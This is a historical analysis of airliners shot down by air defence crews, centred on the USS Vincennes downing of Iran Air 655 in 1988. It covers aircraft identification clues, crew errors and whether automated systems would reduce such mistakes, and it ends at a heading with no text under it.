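# Airliners Shot Down by Air Defence Crews Expecting Attack, and Whether Automation Would Prevent It

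## How an air defence crew identifies an aircraft and decides to fire

Three times since 1988, air defence crews watching for hostile aircraft have mistaken an airliner for a military target and killed everyone aboard. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988 (290 dead). A missile fired from eastern Ukraine destroyed Malaysia Airlines MH17 in July 2014 (298 dead), and an Iranian battery near Tehran hit Ukraine International 752 in January 2020 (176 dead).

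Some people conclude that frightened operators misread their instruments, so machines should do more of the identifying. Others reply that a machine with the same poor evidence and as little time would make much the same mistake. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of what a crew does in the minutes before it fires and how much it can establish from its instruments.

### From detection to launch

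An air defence radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. When successive echoes fit the path of a single moving object, the system opens a track, which is a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and height. The crew links everything it later learns or believes about the aircraft to that track number.

Suppose an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield and heads straight for a warship. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed such an approach in the Persian Gulf in 1988 minute by minute, and the distances here come from it. The ship's radar detects the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. At 360 knots, the aircraft covers six miles a minute. The captain wants to fire before it comes much closer than ten miles, partly because of the weapons it may carry and partly to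 leave room for a second shot. The decision window is the time between noticing a possible threat and the last moment at which firing would still protect the defender. Here it is at most the little over six minutes the aircraft takes to fly 37 miles. In practice it is shorter, because somebody has to notice the track and then get the captain's attention.

An operator then labels the track as, for example, friend, neutral, unknown or hostile. The starting label matters a lot. Aboard the Vincennes, an unidentified aircraft coming out over the water from Iran began as "unknown, assumed enemy", so the crew needed evidence that it was not an enemy.

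While the operators look for that evidence, the crew calls the aircraft by radio. The caller gives the aircraft's course, speed and position and asks the pilot to state their intentions or turn away. American ships in the Gulf did this on 121.5 megahertz, the international distress frequency, and on 243.0 megahertz, the military distress frequency.

The crew also reports to a higher command. In American practice, a senior commander holds the authority to order an engagement and may delegate it. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Counterair Operations*, a regional radar control centre may be the lowest level with that authority when the means of identification are limited. Self-defence is a large exception, because all American rules of engagement (the standing orders on when a crew may fire) preserve a unit's right to defend itself. A captain who believes an aircraft is coming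 to attack his ship can therefore fire without waiting for permission, even though a second opinion would be most useful then.

If the captain decides to fire, the crew assigns missiles to the track, points a fire-control radar at the aircraft and launches. The crew then has little time to reconsider. In July 1988 the target flew only two miles between the launch and the first missile's impact.

### What each clue can prove

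Military planners distinguish two ways of identifying an aircraft. Positive identification uses direct evidence, either a pilot's sighting or a coded reply from the aircraft's equipment that only a friend could send. Procedural identification depends on whether the aircraft keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. One that does counts as harmless, and one that does not may count as hostile. Nearly all the evidence that an aircraft is an airliner is procedural, so a crew can mistake an enemy that follows the procedures for an airliner, or an airliner that has merely left late for an enemy.

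Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system that sends a radio signal to an aircraft, whose transponder answers with a code. Some modes are only for military use, while both military and civil aircraft use Mode III. A valid encrypted reply on a military mode is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but IFF cannot prove that one is hostile, because a missing reply can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or an ally with the wrong settings. The Department of Defense investigators rated Mode III, the mode airliners use, as the least reliable because every aircraft can send it. American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use Modes I, II and III, and Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 had not answered on any mode. Airliners also changed codes as they crossed the Gulf, which added to the confusion.

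A crew can use a flight plan or timetable to check whether a flight is due, but not to confirm that a particular track is that flight. Delayed flights don't appear at their scheduled times, and an attacker could use the timetable to arrive when an airliner is expected. More than a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf region in 1988, and the investigators thought a single ship would have difficulty keeping its airline information current.

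Being inside an air corridor is also weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian, because there are so many corridors. Eighteen routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half its navigable waters, so an attacker who ignored them would still have been inside one about half the time. Iraqi pilots followed the civil routes out to attack shipping and back home. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that an attacker would probably prefer a corridor if it confused his target.

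Speed does not always distinguish an airliner from a fighter, because a climbing airliner and a patrolling fighter can show the same speed on the screen. An Airbus of the period climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460. Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and reached 500 to 550 only when intercepting other aircraft.

Height is better evidence, because an aircraft crossing at 25,000 feet is badly placed to attack a ship. An F-14 carrying ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles of its target. The television-guided Maverick missile, which Iran also had, reached 13 miles at most and required the launching aircraft to keep the target in view. The investigators therefore called altitude one of the most useful signs of harmless intent and proposed that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf. But every airliner is low near its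 airport, and there it becomes important whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. Even a climb does not rule out an attack. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft nine miles off at 13,000 feet could still attack the ship within those nine miles.

Crews also listen for the aircraft's own radar. A fighter's fire-control radar would be strong evidence that the aircraft is hostile, and an airliner's weather radar would be evidence that it is civilian. If crews detect no radar, the aircraft could be either. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and an attack with Maverick missiles does not need radar. The Airbus shot down in July 1988 carried a weather radar of a type that American receivers could recognise, but none of the three American warships in the area detected it.

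An unanswered radio call is perhaps the easiest clue to read too much into. The crew cannot know whether the pilot heard the warning unless he replies or turns. A pilot who has just taken off may miss it because he is busy flying the aircraft and talking to air traffic control. Even a pilot who hears the call may not realise it is meant for him, since the warnings given in 1988 did not make clear which aircraft was being addressed. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton was challenging an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. The crew of British Airways flight 147 acknowledged, turned as the ship directed and at once came close to colliding with another civil aircraft.

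Radar alone seldom fills these gaps. It measures where an object is and how it moves, and the strength of an echo depends on the aircraft's shape and angle as well as its size. Some radars can detect finer features, such as turning engine blades, when the angle is right. The operators on the Vincennes could not even judge a contact's size. Crowe wrote in the Department of Defense report that Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system, was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The investigators found that naval weapons in general could reach targets further away than sensors could evaluate them, and could often react faster. They considered visual identification from another aircraft the only sure way to tell an airliner from a possible attacker, but the American forces in the Gulf had too few aircraft to provide it all the time.

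The civil clues are weaker together than they seem because they are not independent. A pilot who wants to pass for an airliner will send a civil code, fly in a corridor and climb gently on the same flight, so the third sign adds little to the first two. Even if the crew correctly identified an airliner, they would still not know what its pilot intended, because, as the investigators noted, an attacker could use an airliner for a suicide mission.

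### False alarms and misses

A crew can treat a harmless aircraft as hostile (a false alarm) or a hostile one as harmless (a miss). When each clue can look the same for an airliner and an attacker, no firing rule can eliminate both errors.

Suppose the crew combines the clues into a single threat score. Airliners mostly score low and attackers mostly high, but a late, low-flying airliner that ignores the radio will score higher than an attacker posing as a civil aircraft. Changing the score at which the crew fires only trades one kind of error for another. A lower threshold stops more attackers but kills more passengers, and a higher one does the reverse. Better evidence, or more time to collect it, can reduce both kinds of error by making airliners and attackers easier to tell apart.

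The US Navy had made this trade-off a year before Iran Air 655 was shot down. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. This was a miss in the sense used here. The United States then revised its rules of engagement and stressed to captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The change made another miss less likely. Because the ships' means of identifying aircraft had not improved to match, it must also have made a false alarm more likely, though nobody can say by how much.

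The right threshold depends on the harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, which is the share of hostile aircraft among all the aircraft a crew sees. Crews can easily misjudge the base rate. In one week of July 1988, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air traffic control centre in Oman. Yet of the 150 challenges that American ships in the region issued between 2 June and 2 July, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor who judged by the aircraft his ship had challenged would have concluded, correctly, that suspicious contacts nearly always turned out to be military. He could easily have gone on to assume that they were hostile, but the record gives little support for that, since the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a merchant ship was in February.

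### How much the machine does

An air defence system can automate the identification of an aircraft, the decision to shoot at it, or both, each to varying degrees.

At the lowest level of automation, the system displays what its sensors have measured and people do the rest. For identification, Aegis worked roughly this way on the Vincennes. It followed the tracks and showed the IFF replies, and the operators decided what each aircraft was. A more automated system proposes an identity or ranks the threats, and a person accepts or overrules the recommendation. At the next level, the system can prepare the whole engagement and fire once a person consents. In automatic mode, it selects targets and fires at them unless a person stops it.

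In automatic mode, a missile launches unless an operator stops it, so an operator who freezes or is looking at the wrong screen allows a launch that would not have happened if firing needed consent. The argument for accepting this is speed. Crowe described the Silkworm, an Iranian anti-ship missile, as having a flight time of seconds, which is too short for a captain to discuss whether to fire. One ship may use several degrees of automation at once. On 3 July 1988, one of the Vincennes's close-in guns, a last defence against incoming missiles, was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on, while the ship's long-range missiles could not be launched until the captain turned a key.

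Ships with Aegis and batteries of Patriot, an American ground-based missile system, can also assign identities automatically. This saves work when the sky is crowded, but it can give an allied or civil aircraft the wrong identity without anyone having looked at the evidence. The U.S. Air Force tells its planners to use "great caution" with autonomous identification in air defence, citing the risk of friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

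A faster machine would leave the crew more of the decision window for thinking. It would not make the window much longer when the airfield is close to the ship. Crowe defended Aegis on these grounds, saying that the machine could not change the distance. Airliners and attackers could also still look alike to software if it had only the same codes, corridors and missing replies to work from. However, it might read that evidence correctly every time, which a stressed crew may not. How much that would help depends on where in the sequence the crews went wrong.

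### The legal ban, and the shootdowns it grew from

Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, obliges states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". States added it after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, on 31 August 1983, killing 269 people. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, condemned the attack, as ICAO's *Action with Regard to the Downing of the Korean Air Lines Aircraft* (1984) records. ICAO's assembly approved the new article unanimously on 10 May 1984, but 102 states had to ratify it first, as ICAO's *Amendment of Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1984) explains. It entered into force only in 1998, ten years after Iran Air 655 was shot down. The delay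 matters less than it might, because the preamble to ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* states a desire to "reaffirm" the principle, which implies that states already recognised it.

The article preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence. It can restrain a government that knows an aircraft is an airliner, but it does little to protect passengers when the crew sincerely believes the aircraft is a bomber. In September 2026 ICAO restated the ban and asked states to improve coordination between military and civil authorities so that armed forces do not mistake civil aircraft for military targets.

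Korean Air Lines 007 differs from the three airliners above, as does Libyan Arab Airlines 114, a Boeing 727 that Israeli fighters shot down over Sinai in February 1973, killing 108 people. In both cases, fighter pilots came close enough to see the aircraft, and the dispute afterwards was largely about the airliner crew's intentions and the orders from the ground. Siberia Airlines 1812 was destroyed by accident over the Black Sea in October 2001, with 78 people aboard, by a missile that Ukrainian forces had fired at a practice drone during an exercise, when nobody at the launcher was expecting an attack. A crew on a ship or in a missile vehicle that does expect an attack usually can't see the aircraft, and has only its track and whatever other clues the crew can gather before the time to fire runs out.

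## USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, July 1988

### After the Stark

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet taking part in a campaign against tankers carrying Iranian oil attacked the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. The Stark's crew did not fire in defence. Department of Defense investigators listed the attack on the Stark among the factors that influenced Captain William Rogers of the Vincennes when he fired on Iran Air 655 a little over a year later.

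The rules of engagement then in force still required a captain to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But a crew has to infer intent from much the same weak clues it uses for identification. In standing orders from September 1986, the American command in the Gulf had told its ships that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, most likely by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. This made intent harder to infer, because a captain who took it literally could not treat ordinary behaviour as a sign of innocence.

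In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reissued a notice to airmen, a standard warning to pilots. They asked aircraft over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, and warned that an aircraft that did not answer could be at risk. The State Department and ICAO reported that the notice had gone to the Iranian government. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in the short account *The Fog of War* that nobody knows whether the pilot of Iran Air 655 ever saw it.

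An air defence order of May 1988 gave every track that began in Iran the default label "unknown, assumed enemy". That included airliners from Bandar Abbas, a port on the Strait of Hormuz where airlines and the Iranian air force shared an airfield. A month after the shootdown, General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, promised to correct the order.

### Why the crew expected an F-14

On 18 April 1988, American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms in retaliation for a mine that had damaged one of their frigates. Eleven Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas during the fighting that followed. One ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching, and the cruiser USS Wainwright hit and damaged it. Most of the fighting took place where the Vincennes would be on 3 July, and American crews had a recent example of fighters from Bandar Abbas joining a battle at sea.

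At least one F-14 moved to Bandar Abbas from its home airfield on 25 June, and F-14s then flew a patrol every day until 2 July. On three of the last four days, the patrol began at 0700Z (Z marks Greenwich Mean Time, used throughout). Iran Air 655 took off at 0647Z on 3 July. The day before, another American cruiser, USS Halsey, had to warn an F-14 away. Intelligence officers had also predicted an unusual attack over the American holiday weekend of 4 July, and there were reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were training pilots for suicide missions.

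The F-14 was built to fight other aircraft, and its threat to ships was much less clear. When the task force told the Vincennes about the move on 26 June, it described an increased threat to allied aircraft. Cox wrote that there was no intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with anti-ship missiles, although analysts thought it possible because Iranian engineers had adapted other aircraft in similar ways. By 3 July the crew seems to have assumed that any F-14 coming towards them carried such missiles.

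The Vincennes received her orders on 20 April, left San Diego five days later, and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf would normally have attended. She had never been in combat. In an exercise off the Philippines in May, her crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from traffic that included civil flights. But they relied mainly on Mode IV, the encrypted IFF reply, which cannot distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter.

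### The gun battle

At about 0330Z on Sunday 3 July, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven small Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. The number soon grew to 13. The Vincennes headed north to support the frigate and sent its helicopter ahead. At 0615Z the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them, with flashes and puffs of smoke about a hundred yards away. Both warships closed on the boats at high speed. Two boats turned towards them, and Rogers asked for permission to fire. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, checked that the boats were not leaving before giving permission. The Vincennes opened fire at 0643Z, four minutes before the airliner took off.

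Rogers directed the fighting from the combat information centre, a dark room of consoles facing four large screens. He had rearranged the watch for the Gulf. His most trusted air-warfare officer sat on his left as his adviser and also had to report to Less by radio on the air and surface picture. That left the regular post of air-defence coordinator to an officer who had not finished qualifying for it and who, according to the investigators, acted largely as a console operator. The sailors passed their reports over a voice circuit meant for a few senior positions. So many others had joined it that the sound deteriorated, and the crew had to keep switching between it and a second circuit.

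At 0650Z a shell jammed in the forward gun. To aim its rear gun, the ship turned hard at 30 knots and leaned 32 degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks. In the same minute, the crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14.

### Seven minutes in the air

Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 0647Z, 27 minutes late. The control tower had previously warned airliners of fighting in the strait but gave no warning this time. The radar on the Vincennes detected the aircraft at 900 feet, almost as soon as it left the runway, and an operator gave it the default label.

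The sailor in charge of identification then looked for the flight in a timetable at his console. He did not find a match, although Iran Air 655 was in the timetable that American ships had received on 28 June, under Sundays and Tuesdays at 0620Z. Cox attributed his failure to find it partly to the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the late departure.

The ship began radio warnings at 0649Z. At 0650Z the identification supervisor read a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit. Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals intelligence room report an F-14, though the operator there denied doing so. Another sailor labelled the track "F-14", and the label appeared on the large screens. Rogers first became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat at about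 this time, with the flight nearly half over.

At 0651Z the aircraft was 28 miles away. The air-warfare adviser told Less that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that the Vincennes intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned. Less agreed, on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. The equipment that should have shown him the ship's radar picture was not working, so he had no independent evidence that the aircraft was an F-14 and relied on the ship's identification.

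In the same minute, an officer who had watched the aircraft's altitude rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial air) to Rogers and his adviser. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The investigators recorded no further discussion of the suggestion, and the crew did not change the aircraft's label.

When the aircraft reached 20 miles at 0652Z, Rogers held fire because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. He ordered them to point a fire-control radar at it instead. A fighter pilot would normally have a receiver to warn him of this and might turn away, but airliners do not normally carry one. The crew did not assign a radar to the aircraft until after Rogers had turned the firing key, but the adviser thought he saw the aircraft veer towards the Montgomery after the order.

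Rogers received correct reports of the aircraft's range and height until about 0653:45Z, when it was 15 miles away. The sailor who coordinated tactical information then began calling out that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05Z. The first missile left the ship at 0654:22Z and struck at 0654:43Z, eight miles away, and another hit one second later. Within the same minute, the airliner's pilot had made a routine position report to Bandar Abbas, saying he was at 12,000 feet and climbing. The wreckage fell into the sea east of Hengham Island.

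### The warnings nobody answered

Published counts of the warnings differ. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci spoke of 12 in August 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported, while Cox counted 10 from the Vincennes. The Department of Defense timeline lists nine, with five on the military distress frequency and four on the international distress frequency, the last of these four from the frigate USS Sides. The task force briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The pilot of Iran Air 655 could therefore be expected to hear at most four warnings, all within about four minutes of his climb.

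The crew also worded the two sets of calls differently. On the military frequency they addressed an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who did hear those calls would have had good reason to think they were meant for somebody else. On the civil frequency they addressed an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft and gave its course, speed and height.

The American ships could have tried to reach the pilot through air traffic control, but each had only one radio for civil frequencies and kept it on the distress frequency. Changing the radio's settings could take an hour or more. The transmitter was working, since other ships picked up the warnings and the British frigate HMS Beaver recorded them. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency. Admiral Crowe called the pilot's failure to monitor it "significantly negligent".

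An Iranian military patrol plane, a P-3, was flying about 60 miles to the west that morning, where it could have passed the ship's position to an attacker. When the Vincennes challenged it by radio, the pilot replied that he was on a search mission and would keep clear. The airliner did not answer the ship's challenges.

### A reply from the airfield

The Airbus never sent a Mode II reply, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped to send one. The identification supervisor probably read a reply from a different aircraft, likely because of the way his console handled IFF.

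The ship had two ways of reading IFF. Aegis queried aircraft at regular intervals and attached each reply to the track it came from. An operator could also query an aircraft manually from a separate panel, which displayed replies only from a chosen span of distance, called the range gate. When the supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway, the gate was set over Bandar Abbas. The symbol on his screen then followed the airliner, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas until someone moved it by hand.

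He kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate. By then the Airbus was several miles out over the water, but his panel still displayed replies from the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered in Mode II. Its signals would not normally carry so far across the sea, but that morning a layer of air near the surface bent radio waves along the water and greatly extended their range. Analysts found the same effect in the ship's radar recordings.

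This account fits the console recordings and the weather, but it is an inference, since nobody established which aircraft replied. The investigators thought it could have been an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport. Cox considered an F-14 most likely. If he is right, the code was real evidence of an F-14 at Bandar Abbas, and the error was attaching it to the aircraft that had just taken off.

The crew had a chance to catch this mistake at once. After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator interrogated the track again and got only a Mode III reply. Aegis also showed Mode III, code 6760, and no Mode II. Neither result led the crew to drop the label. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent both modes, so once the crew believed they had seen Mode II, the civil code that the airliner was actually sending could not rule out a fighter.

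### What the instruments recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes recorded its radar and IFF data on magnetic tape, along with most of its operators' button presses. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Virginia found the tapes were of excellent quality, and crew members on USS Sides independently remembered a climbing aircraft with a civil code. The table uses the Department of Defense's account to compare the recordings with what people on the Vincennes reported at the time or remembered in the inquiry.

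| | Recorded by the ship's systems | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout; no Mode II | Mode II, code 1100, "F-14" |
| Height at 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| Height at 15 miles | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Height at launch, 10 miles | 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed near launch | 380 to 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
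| Path | In the corridor, 3.35 miles west of its centre line | Leaving its route for an attack position |
| Height at impact | 13,500 feet, at 383 knots | About 7,000 feet |

Some of the statements in the right-hand column influenced the decision, such as the calls that the aircraft was descending. But many of the figures come from interviews held days later, and at least some were misremembered. One supervisor remembered recording 7,800 feet at the moment of impact. The tapes show that the aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell, so he apparently remembered a real reading but got its timing wrong. Other people also remembered the figure from the seconds before launch, and one operator testified that he had not been able to get it out of his mind.

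The calls that the aircraft was descending must have been made at the time, and not just misremembered later, because the officers who received them acted on them. When the aircraft was around 20 miles away, one operator said on another circuit that it was losing height, but did not give its track number. The tactical information coordinator then repeated the claim at every gap in the conversation, and was shouting towards the end. Three others supported him, though Crowe was not sure that they had reached their conclusions independently.

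Correct figures for the aircraft's height and speed were available in the room throughout. At 0652Z a sailor making one of the radio warnings gave the height as 10,000 feet, which agreed with the radar. In the last warning, at 0654Z, another sailor correctly gave the speed as 385 knots. Meanwhile, the ship was sending the true height to other vessels over a data link. Rogers and his adviser both had small screens that could show the height of a selected track. Rogers kept his display on the gunboats and left the air picture to people he considered better trained to read it. His adviser did not look either, and said afterwards that he knew the people reporting to him and "had no reason to doubt them".

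The large screens that everybody faced could show a track's position, course, speed and label, but not its altitude. Anyone who wanted to check whether the aircraft was climbing had to select it on a console and compare successive altitude readings. The mistaken label, however, was visible to the whole room from 0650Z.

Cox offered a different explanation for the reported descent. The airliner had begun as track 4474 on the Vincennes. When Sides reported the same aircraft as track 4131, Aegis matched the two tracks and kept 4131. In Cox's account, Rogers later asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. By then, 4474 was the number of an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending at that speed.

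The Department of Defense timeline gives some support to the theory that the crew mixed up two tracks. HMS Manchester assigned the number 4474 to a friendly jet more than a hundred miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds at 0652Z. The jet's speed was 448 knots, very close to what the crew remembered. But its height was 11,900 feet, and its track disappeared from the system some 40 seconds later, so it is harder to connect with the descent reports, which continued until launch. The investigators concluded that no two aircraft had shared a number and that no mix-up had occurred. They suspected that the coordinator had confused range with height, or that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which navy doctors called "scenario fulfilment". A mix-up could explain the false speed, but probably not all the false heights.

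### What Aegis did and what people did

Without an operator's help, Aegis detected the airliner, opened a track and matched it with the track from USS Sides. It also read the IFF replies and, at 0648Z, marked the track as tactically significant. All the identification data it recorded about the aircraft were correct.

The ship's Aegis system did very little to identify the aircraft. The crew had switched on an automatic identification rule, which would label an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it flew at 55,000 feet or higher and at 1,150 knots or faster. No Airbus could meet those conditions. Two other rules were supposed to alert an operator when an aircraft came within certain distances. The airliner came within both distances, but the recordings contain no alert, and the investigators did not explain why. Crew members applied the default label, read the Mode II code, identified the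 aircraft as an F-14 and kept that identification.

People also carried out the launch, with difficulty. From 0652Z the missile supervisor pressed a button more than 20 times to request a fire-control radar. Every request failed because the air-defence coordinator had not finished his part of the sequence. The coordinator kept pressing "engage" and getting an instruction to select a weapon. He pressed the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The supervisor then got his radar, asked aloud for confirmation and authorised the launch.

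These steps guarded well against an accidental launch, but they did not protect a misidentified aircraft, because none of them required anyone to check the identification again.

The crew fired the long-range missiles by hand on 3 July, when only a close-in gun was in automatic mode. The investigators did not say whether the crew could have set the missiles to fire automatically. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data.

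### What USS Sides concluded

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the north-east, detected the airliner a minute after take-off. They pointed a fire-control radar at it and reported that they had weapons on the target. Two sailors then read the civil code and concluded that it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this regular Iranian service. They said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and shouting in the frigate's control room about a commercial aircraft.

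Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, decided that the aircraft was no threat. He told the Department of Defense investigators that it would not pass close to his ship, that it was sending out no radar signals, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and that earlier flights had been harmless. He noted its altitude, 11,000 feet, and turned his attention to an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft. Cox went further and wrote that Carlson judged it to be an airliner. Carlson did not pass his assessment on to the Vincennes because he assumed that her crew, with far better radar, knew more than he did.

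The crew of Sides showed that the right answer could be reached in the time available, even with less capable equipment. The comparison is imperfect because Carlson's ship was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for her, so some of his reasons for dismissing it would have been weaker on the Vincennes. But the aircraft's civil code and its climb were equally good reasons on both ships. Because Carlson did not speak up, Rogers never heard a second opinion from the captain best placed to give one. Sides was under Rogers's tactical command by 0651Z, which may have made it harder for Carlson to contradict him.

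### Iranian waters and the captain's conduct

The Vincennes entered Iran's territorial waters during the gun battle, according to the Navy's inquiry. The Pentagon left this finding out of the version it published in August 1988, but it appears in the fuller text released later. In their first radio warning, the crew had told the airliner that the ship was in international waters. Crowe told the press the same after the shootdown and, according to Cox, later admitted publicly that he had been wrong. Less did not know where the ship was when he gave permission to fire on the boats.

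Whether the Vincennes had any right to be in Iranian waters depends on who was attacking whom. The rules of engagement barred American ships from those waters but allowed them to pursue an attacker who still posed an imminent threat. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him. Sailors on both ships reported small-arms fire, and a later inspection of the Vincennes found marks on its bow that bullets or shrapnel might have made. But Cox wrote that the boats were not attacking merchant ships at that point and had fired only about ten rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning. The two boats turned towards the cruiser only after it had come at high speed to find them, so the turn is rather weak evidence that they wanted a fight.

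The sources also differ on who sent the ship north. In the Department of Defense timeline, the destroyer squadron's commander ordered it at 0412Z to go and investigate. Cox wrote that Rogers took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station as a precaution, that the squadron commander overruled him, and that Rogers turned back towards the strait when the helicopter crew reported gunfire.

When she fired, the Vincennes was one mile from the centre line of the airway to Dubai, so any airliner following its normal route would have flown almost straight at her. Rogers counted the steady approach among his reasons for believing that the aircraft was hostile. If the ship had stayed at her station farther from Bandar Abbas, the crew would probably have had more time, and there would have been no gun battle for them to connect with the airliner's take-off.

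Rogers had a reputation for aggression before that morning. Cox reported that others called the Vincennes "robo-cruiser", partly for her technology and partly for the way he handled her, and that he had repeatedly asked Less for a more active role. Some captains in the area thought he had brought his predicament on himself. A navy camera crew on board filmed confusion, shouting and cheering. Yet he dealt with the aircraft more cautiously than this suggests, asking Less to approve the engagement and letting the aircraft come well inside the 20 miles at which he had said he would fire. His aggressiveness better explains why the ship was under the airway than why he believed the aircraft was an F-14, since his crew made that identification.

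The navy disciplined nobody. Crist had censured one officer, but the Department of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice, and Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his time in command. Iran has always maintained that the Americans shot the airliner down deliberately. The recordings are strong evidence against this, because they show the Vincennes crew reporting an F-14 to Less three minutes before Rogers fired. The crew believed for some time afterwards that they had shot down an F-14. They reported this at 0719Z, and at 1630Z, hours after the task force had learned that Iran Air 655 was overdue at Dubai, the ship's written report still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

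## What investigators and psychologists made of the Vincennes error, 1988 to 2000

Rear Admiral Fogarty took 25 days to report on why the crew of the Vincennes had described a diving fighter while their ship was recording a climbing airliner. The tapes and the testimony differed so much that he asked the navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. Using their opinion, he wrote in the Department of Defense report that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Task fixation means concentrating so hard on one job as to miss other information. Fogarty considered the Aegis data accurate and the system's performance excellent.

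Time reported in August 1988 that sceptics in Washington took the early leaks about "human error" as an attempt to protect Aegis, the main defence of the navy's 14 carrier battle groups. The navy had a strong interest in blaming human error. But the crew of USS Sides, using different equipment, also saw the airliner climbing, so the sensors were almost certainly right. It was harder to explain why several people had reported the opposite of what their instruments showed, and to tell whether those reports had made any difference.

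### Scenario fulfilment and the false descent

Scenario fulfilment, the navy doctors' term, starts with a belief about what is happening, in this case that an F-14 was coming to attack. The person accepts new information that fits the belief and overlooks or misreads information that doesn't. He doesn't notice himself doing this, so he is not lying.

Fogarty applied the idea mainly to the tactical information coordinator, the sailor who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending. The sailor had been convinced it was an F-14 since hearing a Mode II reply announced. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was inexperienced and weak, and began to take the lead himself. He testified that he used every gap on the voice circuit because he feared his superiors were forgetting the aircraft during the gun battle. The read-out at his own station would have shown the height rising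 steadily. General Crist accepted the doctors' theory because he could find no logical explanation for the sailor's reports.

If the theory is right, the crew's mistakes should make the aircraft seem to be attacking, and should come after they had decided it was an F-14. Both are largely true. The crew described the aircraft as lower, faster and on a more threatening course than it was, and they reported a descent after the F-14 announcement. Even an overestimate of its altitude made an attack seem more likely. One operator remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was at 8,400, which made his later figure of 7,800 look like a steep dive.

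But stress cannot be the whole explanation, because the officer who suggested a commercial aircraft and the sailors who broadcast the correct height were working in the same room. The theory also doesn't predict which reading a person will get wrong, or by how much. An investigator could apply it after almost any mistake that matched what someone expected. The doctors wrote only that the concept could apply in this case.

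Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator or his listeners had confused range with height, which appeared on the same small read-out. This would explain why, according to Crist, the coordinator reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet with every mile. Anyone who took ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles for heights in thousands of feet would have pictured the aircraft diving in a straight line at the ship. The mistake would also explain why the coordinator remembered a height of 10,000 feet at ten miles. It does not explain why several others remembered about 7,800 feet, or why one operator thought the aircraft had begun to descend more than 20 miles out.

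The two explanations are compatible. A tired man can confuse two numbers, and he is less likely to notice the mistake if the wrong number fits what he already believes.

### The reassigned track number

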